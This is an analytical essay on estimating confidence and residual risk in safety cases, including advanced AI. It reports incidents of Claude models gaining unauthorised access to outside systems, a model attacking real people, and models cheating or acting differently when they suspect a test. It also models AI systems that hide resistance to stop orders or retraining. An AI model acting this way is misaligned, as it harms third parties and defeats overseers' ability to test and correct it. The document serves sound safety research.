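Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and then asked whether using it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen (62%) agreed, four of them strongly, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

This shows that the method seemed sensible to experts, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. People who have just watched researchers present their work may want to be helpful, and Graydon and Holloway found no mention of precautions against this. The experts also had no results to judge from. To know whether the method improves accuracy, they would have needed to know how well analysts choose its inputs, which nobody had measured.

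The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed were much less favourable, and most disliked quantitative methods. The two studies are compatible, because one group was judging a particular method just after a presentation and the other was judging quantitative methods in general. Neither group had much relevant experience.

The interviews are more informative about why people don't use the methods. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees mentioned the extra work, and twelve mentioned the lack of usable guidance. Nine worried that results would depend on who did the assessment, which is the repeatability problem again. One of them asked whom to believe if two assessors entered completely different numbers. Nine also asked how to become confident in a confidence assessment, and some of them had the same worry about methods without numbers. For example, engineers who search for defeaters have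 no clear rule for when to stop.

Yet 17 of the 19 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. Nearly all of them had assessed it by review, defeaters or checklists, so their answers support examining the argument closely but provide little evidence about calculating confidence.

### Effort, and a method called Certus

The complaint about extra work is plausible for some of the twelve methods. Zhao's method requires twelve network nodes, nine probabilities and a conditional probability table for every step of reasoning. Nair's requires at least 51 new entries for every item of evidence. The CERN argument has 70 items of evidence, so Nair's method would add at least 3,570 entries to the 506 of all kinds already there. Graydon and Holloway found no data on whether any of the methods was practical for arguments of this size.

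Diemert and Weber have since built a model to estimate the effort. It treats an argument as a regular tree and counts the decisions an analyst must make for each claim and each item of evidence. They based the tree's size on six published arguments, which gave 226 claims and 132 items of evidence. For the average case, they assume that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five, that each decision about how to combine confidence takes 30 seconds, and that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes.

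They apply the model to Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, Idmessaoud and colleagues' Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus:

| | Certus | Bayesian | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, average case | 390 | 480 | 735 |
| Hours, average case | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| Decisions, worst case | 10,141 | 971 | 1,716 |
| Hours, worst case | 270 | 18 | 34 |

The 270 hours must be a mistake, because the model's formula gives about 94. More importantly, Diemert and Weber chose the 30 seconds and the five minutes by intuition rather than measuring them, and they describe the results as rough illustrations. Allowing five minutes for each item of evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian method. If reading and judging each item, such as a test report, took an hour, both totals would be above 130 hours and the difference between the methods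 would hardly matter.

If the estimates are even roughly right, though, the extra work is a small part of the total. The CERN argument has 330 entries if one counts only claims, evidence, defeaters and residual doubts, as Diemert and Weber do. That is close to the size in the model. The argument took 91.9 working days to write, or about 735 hours at eight hours a day, so another 13 to 26 hours would add between 2% and 4%. A project that has time to write a safety case this large probably has time for the calculation, so the stronger objection is still that nobody knows whether to believe the result.

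Certus is a small programming language for describing confidence. An analyst gives each item of evidence one of nine levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain", and writes a short expression for each claim that calculates its level from the levels of the claims and evidence supporting it. The levels are fuzzy sets, so a belief can belong partly to one level and partly to the next. The analyst can use ready-made expressions, such as one that takes the lowest level among the supporting claims or one that roughly averages their levels, or write a custom expression for a particular step.

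The low estimate for Certus depends on how long the custom expressions take. Diemert and Weber assume that one step in five needs one, close to the 21% found in an earlier case study, and count fewer than two decisions for each. In the worst case they count about 44, because the analyst has to specify a result for every combination of levels. If each custom expression in the average case took 44 decisions, the estimate would rise from 13 hours to about 29, more than for either of the other methods. Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases, which the paper discloses.

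Certus can avoid one of the main faults that Graydon and Holloway found. If confidence that a hazard is under control is "certain" for 20 hazards and "low" for another, the expression that takes the lowest level gives "low" for the whole system, and splitting a hazard into parts at the same level doesn't change the result. But the averaging expression would give a result close to "certain" for the same 21 hazards. Two analysts who agreed on all the evidence could therefore report opposite conclusions unless they had agreed beforehand which expression to use.

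## Confidence estimates in safety cases for advanced AI

Engineers developed most of these methods for machines whose failures they could list and often count. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Steve Barrett and five colleagues, applies one of them, the 2022 version of Assurance 2.0, to part of an advanced AI model's safety case about cyberattacks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since rated the risk that its own models will misbehave, but in words rather than numbers.

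### Seven days to take a model offline

Barrett and colleagues started from a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do harm. The template's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This claim has two subclaims: the model would not help attackers with known kinds of attack, and it poses no risk of new kinds.

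Testers can check a model's skill only at known attacks, so the template relies on watching for new ones after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part of the argument with hypothetical details. They supposed that no new kind of attack had ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. On that assumption, a developer who can detect an attack and take the model offline within a week should be able to prevent a loss of that size.

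The week has three stages. For each, they assumed one probability that the evidence establishes the claim and another that a side-claim holds, such as that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown was realistic:

| Stage | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
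| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh number, 0.8, is their confidence that the stages follow each other without delay. Multiplying the three products gives about 22%, and including the seventh number lowers this to 17%. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero.

Barrett and colleagues chose these inputs only to illustrate the arithmetic, although Bloomfield and Rushby later described the 48%, 81% and 56% as estimates. The 22% is therefore not evidence about any real developer. The calculation does show that the rules require high confidence in every component. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, an assessor can have at most 5 percentage points of doubt in total. Split equally among seven components, that is 0.71 points each, so each needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The product rule gives almost the same answer,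 because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If any one component were at 95%, the other six would have to be certain.

This seven-component example is a small fragment of a safety case. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%, and even 95% may be far too low for a claim about catastrophic harm.

Extra evidence for one stage raises the overall result only a little. Barrett and colleagues mention two ways to detect new attacks: monitoring criminals' online chats and sharing reports between companies' security teams. If each justified a confidence of 0.6 and they were independent, together they would justify 0.84. The overall result would rise only from 17% to 24%, because the other six numbers would stay the same.

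In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the product rule was exact for this argument. The deadline for updating the safety case is measured from detection, and the deadline for removal is measured from when the top claim becomes false. Each figure is therefore conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, so multiplying the figures gives the chain of conditional probabilities described earlier.

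Multiplying the conditional probabilities is right if the question is whether every stage will meet its own deadline. But the parent claim is only that the whole process takes at most seven days. If detection took two days and the update three, the model could still be offline by day six, so the probability of the seven-day claim could be higher than the product. Barrett and colleagues noted this slack between stages. They also noted that one budget and one team might serve all three stages, which an assessor would have to allow for when estimating the conditional probabilities.

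### A panel of language models

The Delphi method is a common way to collect expert opinion. Experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as futurist, economist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied least between rounds, which favors consistent answers whether or not they are right.

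The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

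The human forecasts came from the day each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the end of the model's training data. Barrett and colleagues reasonably say this put the panel at a disadvantage. But good calibration is not enough. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not distinguish any question from another. The panel was also more likely to be wrong on questions where the copies disagreed more (p = 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). If that result held up, disagreement could serve as a warning.

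The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber safety case were to be sustained. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67%), that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that attackers' own data may undermine the evaluation (73%). It put the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%.

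If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none would be sustained would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of them. The seven high figures are so close together that they hardly help a team choose between them. Some defeaters state only that something *may* happen, so it is unclear what event the probability refers to.

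Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. That is good repeatability, one of the three properties that Graydon and Holloway wanted to test, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Newer models are much more capable and would probably forecast better, but their copies could still share mistakes, and the Metaculus test would still cover only questions that somebody can eventually settle. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to keep running such panels for now, perhaps with help from language models.

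### Assessing a harm that nobody can describe

One doubt about the seven-day argument is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. This doubt is more serious because the $1 billion figure excludes losses from before an attack is detected.

If the developer improves its monitoring but can't remove this doubt entirely, it has to assess how likely the harm is and how bad it could be before accepting what remains as a residual doubt. But the developer is monitoring because nobody can describe the attacks in advance, and monitoring doesn't improve its estimates of the damage from an unknown attack or the chance of missing one.

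Barrett and colleagues think the same circular reasoning will appear in other safety cases for advanced AI. Unforeseen abilities lead developers to rely on monitoring, and doubts about the monitoring lead back to the unforeseen abilities. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, which means arguing that society or the developer could withstand the harm whatever form it took. They also propose a new category, *contextual doubt*, for threats outside the developer's control. Developers can use this category to include such threats in the argument, but it does not help them estimate how large the threats are.

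### What the exercise was good for

Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible absolute figures are very hard to obtain and that confidence in a complete cyber safety case could easily fall to zero under the two rules. They still recommend the process because it requires developers to state their side-claims, look for defeaters and ask outsiders to attack the argument.

The strongest argument for using the numbers is that they help in deciding what to investigate next. Under the assumptions behind these estimates, refuting the doubt about late detection would raise the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall result from 17% to 25%. Refuting the doubt that managers under pressure would shut the model down would raise the overall result only to 20%. This comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because under the product rule, raising 0.6 to 0.85 multiplies the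 result by 1.42 whatever the other six numbers are.

Barrett and colleagues' formula for setting priorities is weaker. It adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the gain from refuting it, then divides by the effort required. The detection doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38, and the shutdown doubt scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. Because the probabilities are much larger than the gains, a detection doubt with no effect on the result would still score 1.25. Barrett and colleagues do advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

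Their evidence that the process improves safety cases comes from their own experience with a fragment of one. Most of the improvements they describe come from checking the logic and searching for defeaters, which engineers can do without calculating anything. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

One proposal is to show executives deciding on a release four things together: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. It would also define "unacceptable risk" numerically, for example as more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion.

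### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's ratings are much shorter and concern misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues something its developer would object to. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions.

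In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) also gave a separate degree of confidence in words. It was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. If "moderately confident" means 80%, and sabotage requires both the goals and the ability, the remaining doubt is 4% when the two judgements are independent and as much as 20% when they share a weakness. Neither figure is "very low" for a catastrophe, and Anthropic also did not consider the two judgements sufficient. It went on to analyse the most plausible routes to sabotage one at a time.

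In an April 2026 update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept its earlier risk label of "very low" but said the risk was "higher than for previous models".

Later ratings appeared in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 25 June because the risk was listed as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the relevant section. Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low", because Fable 5 had that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying traits.

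That comparison depended on the rating for Fable 5, which soon came into question. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low". In its next system card, it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are configurations of one model, so the same comparison would presumably now put Opus 5 at "low" as well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth in August, in transcripts the search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts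 and found no others as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the April and June ratings of "very low". Its discovery showed that the company had been missing relevant evidence, although it did not make the models more dangerous.

### A formula filled in with words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out its argument about misalignment in eight claims. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February had named topics, such as "Prior expectations". The August headings are statements that a reader can dispute:

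| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could undermine oversight unnoticed | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts | "low" |
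| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | Threat modelling | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | "low" |

The argument has the form of a calculation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by a writer who regularly reviews such documents, quotes the steps. Anthropic divides the risk into known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment, and breaks each one down:

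risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

But Anthropic describes each part of the formula in words and combines these descriptions by judgement, using none of the confidence methods described so far. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure its parts.

Readers can interpret verbal estimates of confidence very differently. For example, unknown pervasive misalignment is described as "very unlikely", and its harm as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Both are ordinary readings of the phrases. Decision-makers had the same problem with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs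 invasion.

Anthropic's claims led it to a risk rating of "very low", but it settled on "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The rating therefore combines risk and confidence. This is defensible if it describes expected harm, because a small chance of being badly wrong raises the average, as it did for the twelve experts who judged a safety-critical system. But someone who reads only "low" cannot tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the company has become less sure.

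Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but finds several of the claims weak. Some of his objections are about how the claims fit together:

- The total cannot be smaller than its parts. Claim 8 rates one part "low", so the overall risk could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims established.
- If unknown pervasive misalignment exists, it has escaped detection, so safeguards that depend on detection have probably failed too. Mowshowitz therefore rejects claim 6.
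- Several claims depend on claim 1. If the models do have strong covert capabilities, a lack of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.
- Claim 7 relies on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers or sabotaging safety research. Planning for eight known routes doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle one that nobody had listed.

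Engineers who write safety cases would recognise all four. Claim 7 is the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, and claim 1 is a shared weakness like the faulty specification in Littlewood and Wright's network. With a numerical method, Anthropic would have had to state how much its confidence in the other claims would drop if claim 1 were false, though the method would not have shown how likely that was.

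Anthropic publishes numbers for individual tests. Its November system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model recognised that it was being tested and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell how much the 43% should affect confidence in the rating.

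Later system cards have built on the August argument instead of repeating it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the assessment "remains" low, as set out in August. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the corresponding section for Mythos 5.2 a "delta", a list of changes to the earlier assessment. This saves work, but a mistake in the August argument would carry over to every model whose rating relies on it.

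### Outside reviews and official guidance

Barrett and colleagues wanted people outside the company to search for defeaters. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For its review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent in March.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI could take over AI research. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which could also be dangerous. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Outside reviewers found a similar gap in the reasoning of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, which was missing side-claims. A confidence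 calculation takes the argument as given, so it would not have revealed either gap.

METR's review of the August misalignment argument was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it "relatively lightweight" and say it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

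The August report also contains a review written by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, one concern in the review is that Anthropic's models might do well on the alignment assessment because the company knows what it is going to measure. This criticism is fair, and including it improves the report. But Claude belongs to the same family as the models under review, so a flaw they share could affect both their behaviour and Claude's assessment of it.

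In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard for advanced AI like those for cars and aircraft software, and of no standard guidelines on how its developers should assess confidence. They recommended writing such guidelines, which regulators could then require developers to follow.

A developer working under its own policy also sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's August report revised two of them, for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects the company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but would still like companies to keep to thresholds they set in advance, even when doing so seems unnecessary.

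## What a residual-risk figure about AI accepting oversight can show

A rating such as Anthropic's "low" combines the risk from the models with doubt about the argument. A short formula keeps the two apart:

total risk = confidence in the argument × risk if it is right + doubt about the argument × risk if it is wrong

The confidence and the doubt add up to 1. The last term includes an estimate of how bad things are if the argument fails, which a confidence figure leaves out.

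### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from the basic rules of probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied it to catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. In their example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion, which is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

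Flaws are probably at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

The safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, relied on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, more than a million times the published risk.

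The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to make the argument if the Earth had been destroyed. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held. Since a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is wrong.

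Making the published figure smaller barely lowers the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report in the first example had given that figure instead of one in a billion, the total would have dropped by only a tenth of one percent.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the reported figure. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but reply that when the reported figure is tiny, almost any other value is higher. They add that the correction matters little for larger risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

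Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula at the end of their December 2025 report, under the name "chain of confidence". They cite a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency guide on software for nuclear plants. They offer the formula as a supplement to their method and do not give a worked example.

### One claim, three totals

In an invented example, a developer claims that its model resists at most 1 in 10,000 attempts by authorised people to stop or change it. An assessor thinks the model would resist 5% of attempts if the argument for this claim fails. For the three kinds of evidence, the assessor has confidence of 0.9 in the behavioural tests, 0.85 in the model's own reports and 0.8 in the interpretability findings.

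The combination rules described earlier turn these three numbers into very different levels of confidence, and the formula turns those into very different risks:

| How the three kinds of evidence relate | Confidence | Total risk | Total if the claim is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | 0.997 | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with full overlap | 0.9 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
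| All three must hold, relationship unknown | 0.55 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |

For the middle row, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00009 + 0.005. The total rises from 1 in 4,000 in the first row to 1 in 44 in the last, a factor of 90, although the evidence and the assessor's opinion of each piece are the same in every row.

The last column shows the total if the developer makes the claim a hundred times stricter and the assessor's confidence stays the same. The total falls by 40% in the first row, less than 2% in the second and about a quarter of a percent in the third. In the second and third rows, almost all the risk comes from doubt about the argument. The assessor would need to be 99.8% confident for that doubt to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the total. With a claim of 1 in 1,000,000, the assessor would need to be 99.998% confident for the doubt to add no more than the claim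 itself.

The 5% matters as much as the confidence. Changing it to 0.5% would lower the total in the middle row to 0.0006, and changing it to 50% would raise the total to 0.05. Ord and colleagues consider this number the hardest in the formula to estimate, because it concerns what happens if the analysts' understanding is wrong.

The total is also an average of two different situations. In the middle row, there is a 90% chance that the number of refusals in 1,000 attempts at correction will be close to zero and a 10% chance that it will be around 50, which gives an average of about five. The chance of no refusals is 81%, whereas it would be 0.6% if every attempt carried an independent risk of 0.0051. The developer should therefore expect a long period without trouble even when the average looks alarming.

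Loosening the claim can lower the calculated figure more than tightening it does, even when the evidence, and therefore the risk, has not changed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the choice as one between a very strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. If the developer claims only 1 in 1,000 and the assessor's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the formula gives 0.0035 instead of 0.0051. But the looser claim is false only in the worse cases, so the risk if it is false must be higher than 5%, and an assessor who keeps the 5% figure understates the total risk.

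### How often do arguments about oversight fail?

Ord and colleagues could start from retraction rates, but nobody has a comparable record for arguments that an AI model accepts oversight. To build one, researchers would need many such arguments and would have to follow the models long enough to learn which arguments were wrong. If a model secretly resisted correction, they would record the argument about it as correct.

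A good track record is also weaker evidence for a model than for a machine. Suppose the assessor had the same 10% doubt about the infusion pump's cut-off, and thought that a bad cut-off would fail 5% of the time. A bad one would have only a 0.6% chance of working 100 times in a row, so 100 successes would shrink the doubt from 10% to less than 0.1%. But a model that resists only when it has a lot to lose could easily obey its first 100 orders, so its obedience would leave the doubt close to 10%.

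Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument against smaller, more common events that it also predicts. A developer could count how often its model ignores minor restrictions, such as an instruction to leave a file alone. Frequent violations would be good reason to distrust the argument, but finding none would be less informative, because a model may obey minor instructions and still resist a major one.

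Engineers also lack an agreed list of defeaters for this claim. Barrett and colleagues drew up a checklist for arguments that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, but an argument about a disposition has different defeaters. The model might accept orders from its usual operator but not from a stranger, stop its own work but leave another program running, or accept being stopped but not being retrained. Two teams would write different lists, and neither could tell how much it had missed.

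Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation, which is a useful guide when looking for such failures. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In an argument about oversight, the theory might be that a disposition seen in small tasks carries over to large ones. The model would be the assumption that the test situations resemble real ones, and the calculation would include marking the results. Engineers can recheck the marking and improve the test situations, but they have no established theory of how dispositions carry over, so even a rough error rate for that part of the argument would be a guess.

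### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

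In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

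A small experiment on a different model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

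Neither study measured whether models accept correction. Together they show that an assessor cannot adjust a test result by multiplying it by a standard factor, because even the direction of the error varies.

A further problem with a model's own reports is that even a correct answer about its conduct might not let a developer predict what it will do. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

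Because behavioural tests and self-reports can fail for the same reason, treating them as independent is hard to defend. A calculation with 1,000 imaginary models shows the effect. Of these, 720 accept oversight, 230 resist it openly, and 50 resist it but hide this whenever anyone is checking. The numbers below reproduce the assessor's confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 exactly:

| | Accept | Resist openly | Resist and hide it | Share that accept |
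|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 720 | 230 | 50 | 72% |
| Pass the behavioural tests | 720 | 30 | 50 | 90% |
| Give reassuring reports | 720 | 77 | 50 | 85% |
| Show nothing suspicious to interpretability tools | 720 | 148 | 32 | 80% |
| All three | 720 | 6 | 32 | 95% |

The last row assumes that, within each group, passing one check makes a model no more likely to pass another. Of the models that pass all three checks, 5.1% resist oversight, compared with 0.3% if the checks were fully independent. The total risk is 0.0026. Five out of six of the remaining resisters are hiding their resistance.

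### The NASA counterexamples, applied to oversight

An average can hide weak evidence here, as it did with the hazards. Suppose the developer divides the claim into 20 equally weighted parts. Nineteen are claims that the model obeys stop orders, one for each kind of task. The last is the claim that the model accepts retraining that would change its goals. The assessor is 95% sure of each of the nineteen but only 10% sure of the last, because in a test the model tried to avoid retraining.

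The average confidence in the 20 parts is 90.75%, and with that average the formula gives a total risk of 0.0047. But confidence that all 20 parts are true cannot exceed 10%, and using that figure instead gives a total risk of at least 0.045, nearly ten times as high.

Regrouping the parts has a similar effect. If the developer lists stop orders as a single part, the average falls to 52.5% and the total rises to 0.024. A developer can therefore cut the published risk to a fifth by splitting stop orders into nineteen parts, without running any new tests.

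Better weights would remove the effect of splitting, but they are hard to choose. Stop orders are far more common than retraining, so if results were weighted by frequency, the retraining result would barely affect the figure. Yet that result may be more serious, since a model that avoids retraining keeps whatever goals made it resist.

The soundness check that Bloomfield and Rushby require would stop this calculation, but only because reviewers can see the bad evidence. If the model had recognised the retraining test and cooperated, the reviewers would have had 20 strong subclaims and no reason to stop the calculation.

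### Numbers, words or comparisons

A developer could publish the total risk with a range. Whoever releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Ord and colleagues think even crude estimates can change how people see a risk. When nobody knows how the lines of evidence relate, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend repeating the calculation under different assumptions and investigating further if the answer changes much.

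In the invented example, if confidence lies anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, and the risk if the argument fails anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, the total risk lies between about 1 in 8,700 and 1 in 4. A range this wide is still useful if all of it falls on one side of a limit. For example, the whole range exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer could not meet that limit with a claim of exactly 1 in 10,000, because doubt about the argument only adds to the total. But a range covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary.

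The second option is to publish the argument and its open doubts in words, with no overall number. This fits Graydon and Holloway's doubts about relying on calculated confidence. Readers can learn more about what to investigate from a sentence such as "we could not show that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test" than from the figure 0.0051. But they have to guess how large the developer thinks the doubt is. A verbal judgement is also harder to show wrong later, so developers have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

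A third group would calculate numbers but use them only for comparison. In the table of 1,000 models, improving the behavioural tests so that 3 open resisters pass instead of 30 would lower the total from 0.0026 to 0.0023. Improving the interpretability tools so that 5 hidden resisters pass instead of 32 would lower it to 0.0009. The figure of 50 hidden resisters is a guess, but with the other figures unchanged, the interpretability work lowers the total more as long as there are more than about 11 hidden resisters. The ranking is therefore much less sensitive to the guess than the total is.

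Comparing two models is riskier, because one may have a stronger tendency than the other to behave well in tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated nearly eight times as often as Fable 5.2 with the line about the benchmark (53% against 7%), but less than twice as often without it (57% against 34%).

Residual-risk figures about whether an AI will accept oversight are most defensible when a developer uses them to decide what to work on next for a single model. A range is useful mainly for showing that a very low published figure cannot be right. A single total is the hardest to defend because it depends most on inputs that nobody knows how to estimate. In all three cases, readers still need the list of open doubts to judge the inputs for themselves.

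### Questions to ask about a published figure

- *What is it the chance of, and over what period?* A 1 in 10,000 chance per order means about one refusal every ten days for a model that receives 1,000 orders a day. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year is a completely different claim.
- *Does it include the chance that the argument is wrong?* If it does not, the true risk could be many times higher, especially if the figure is very small.
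- *What risk did the assessors assume if the argument fails, and why?* The total is roughly proportional to this number whenever doubt about the argument dominates.
- *How did they combine the evidence?* They should give the result under at least one less favourable rule and name any weakness that the lines of evidence share.
- *Which results would have been different if the model had been hiding its resistance?* Evidence that would look the same either way should not raise anyone's confidence.
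- *What is the weakest part of the argument?* The lowest individual figure should appear next to any average, along with the doubts that remain open and the names of the people outside the company who looked for more.
- *Who set the limit, and when?* A limit that the developer chose after seeing the result is not much of a test.
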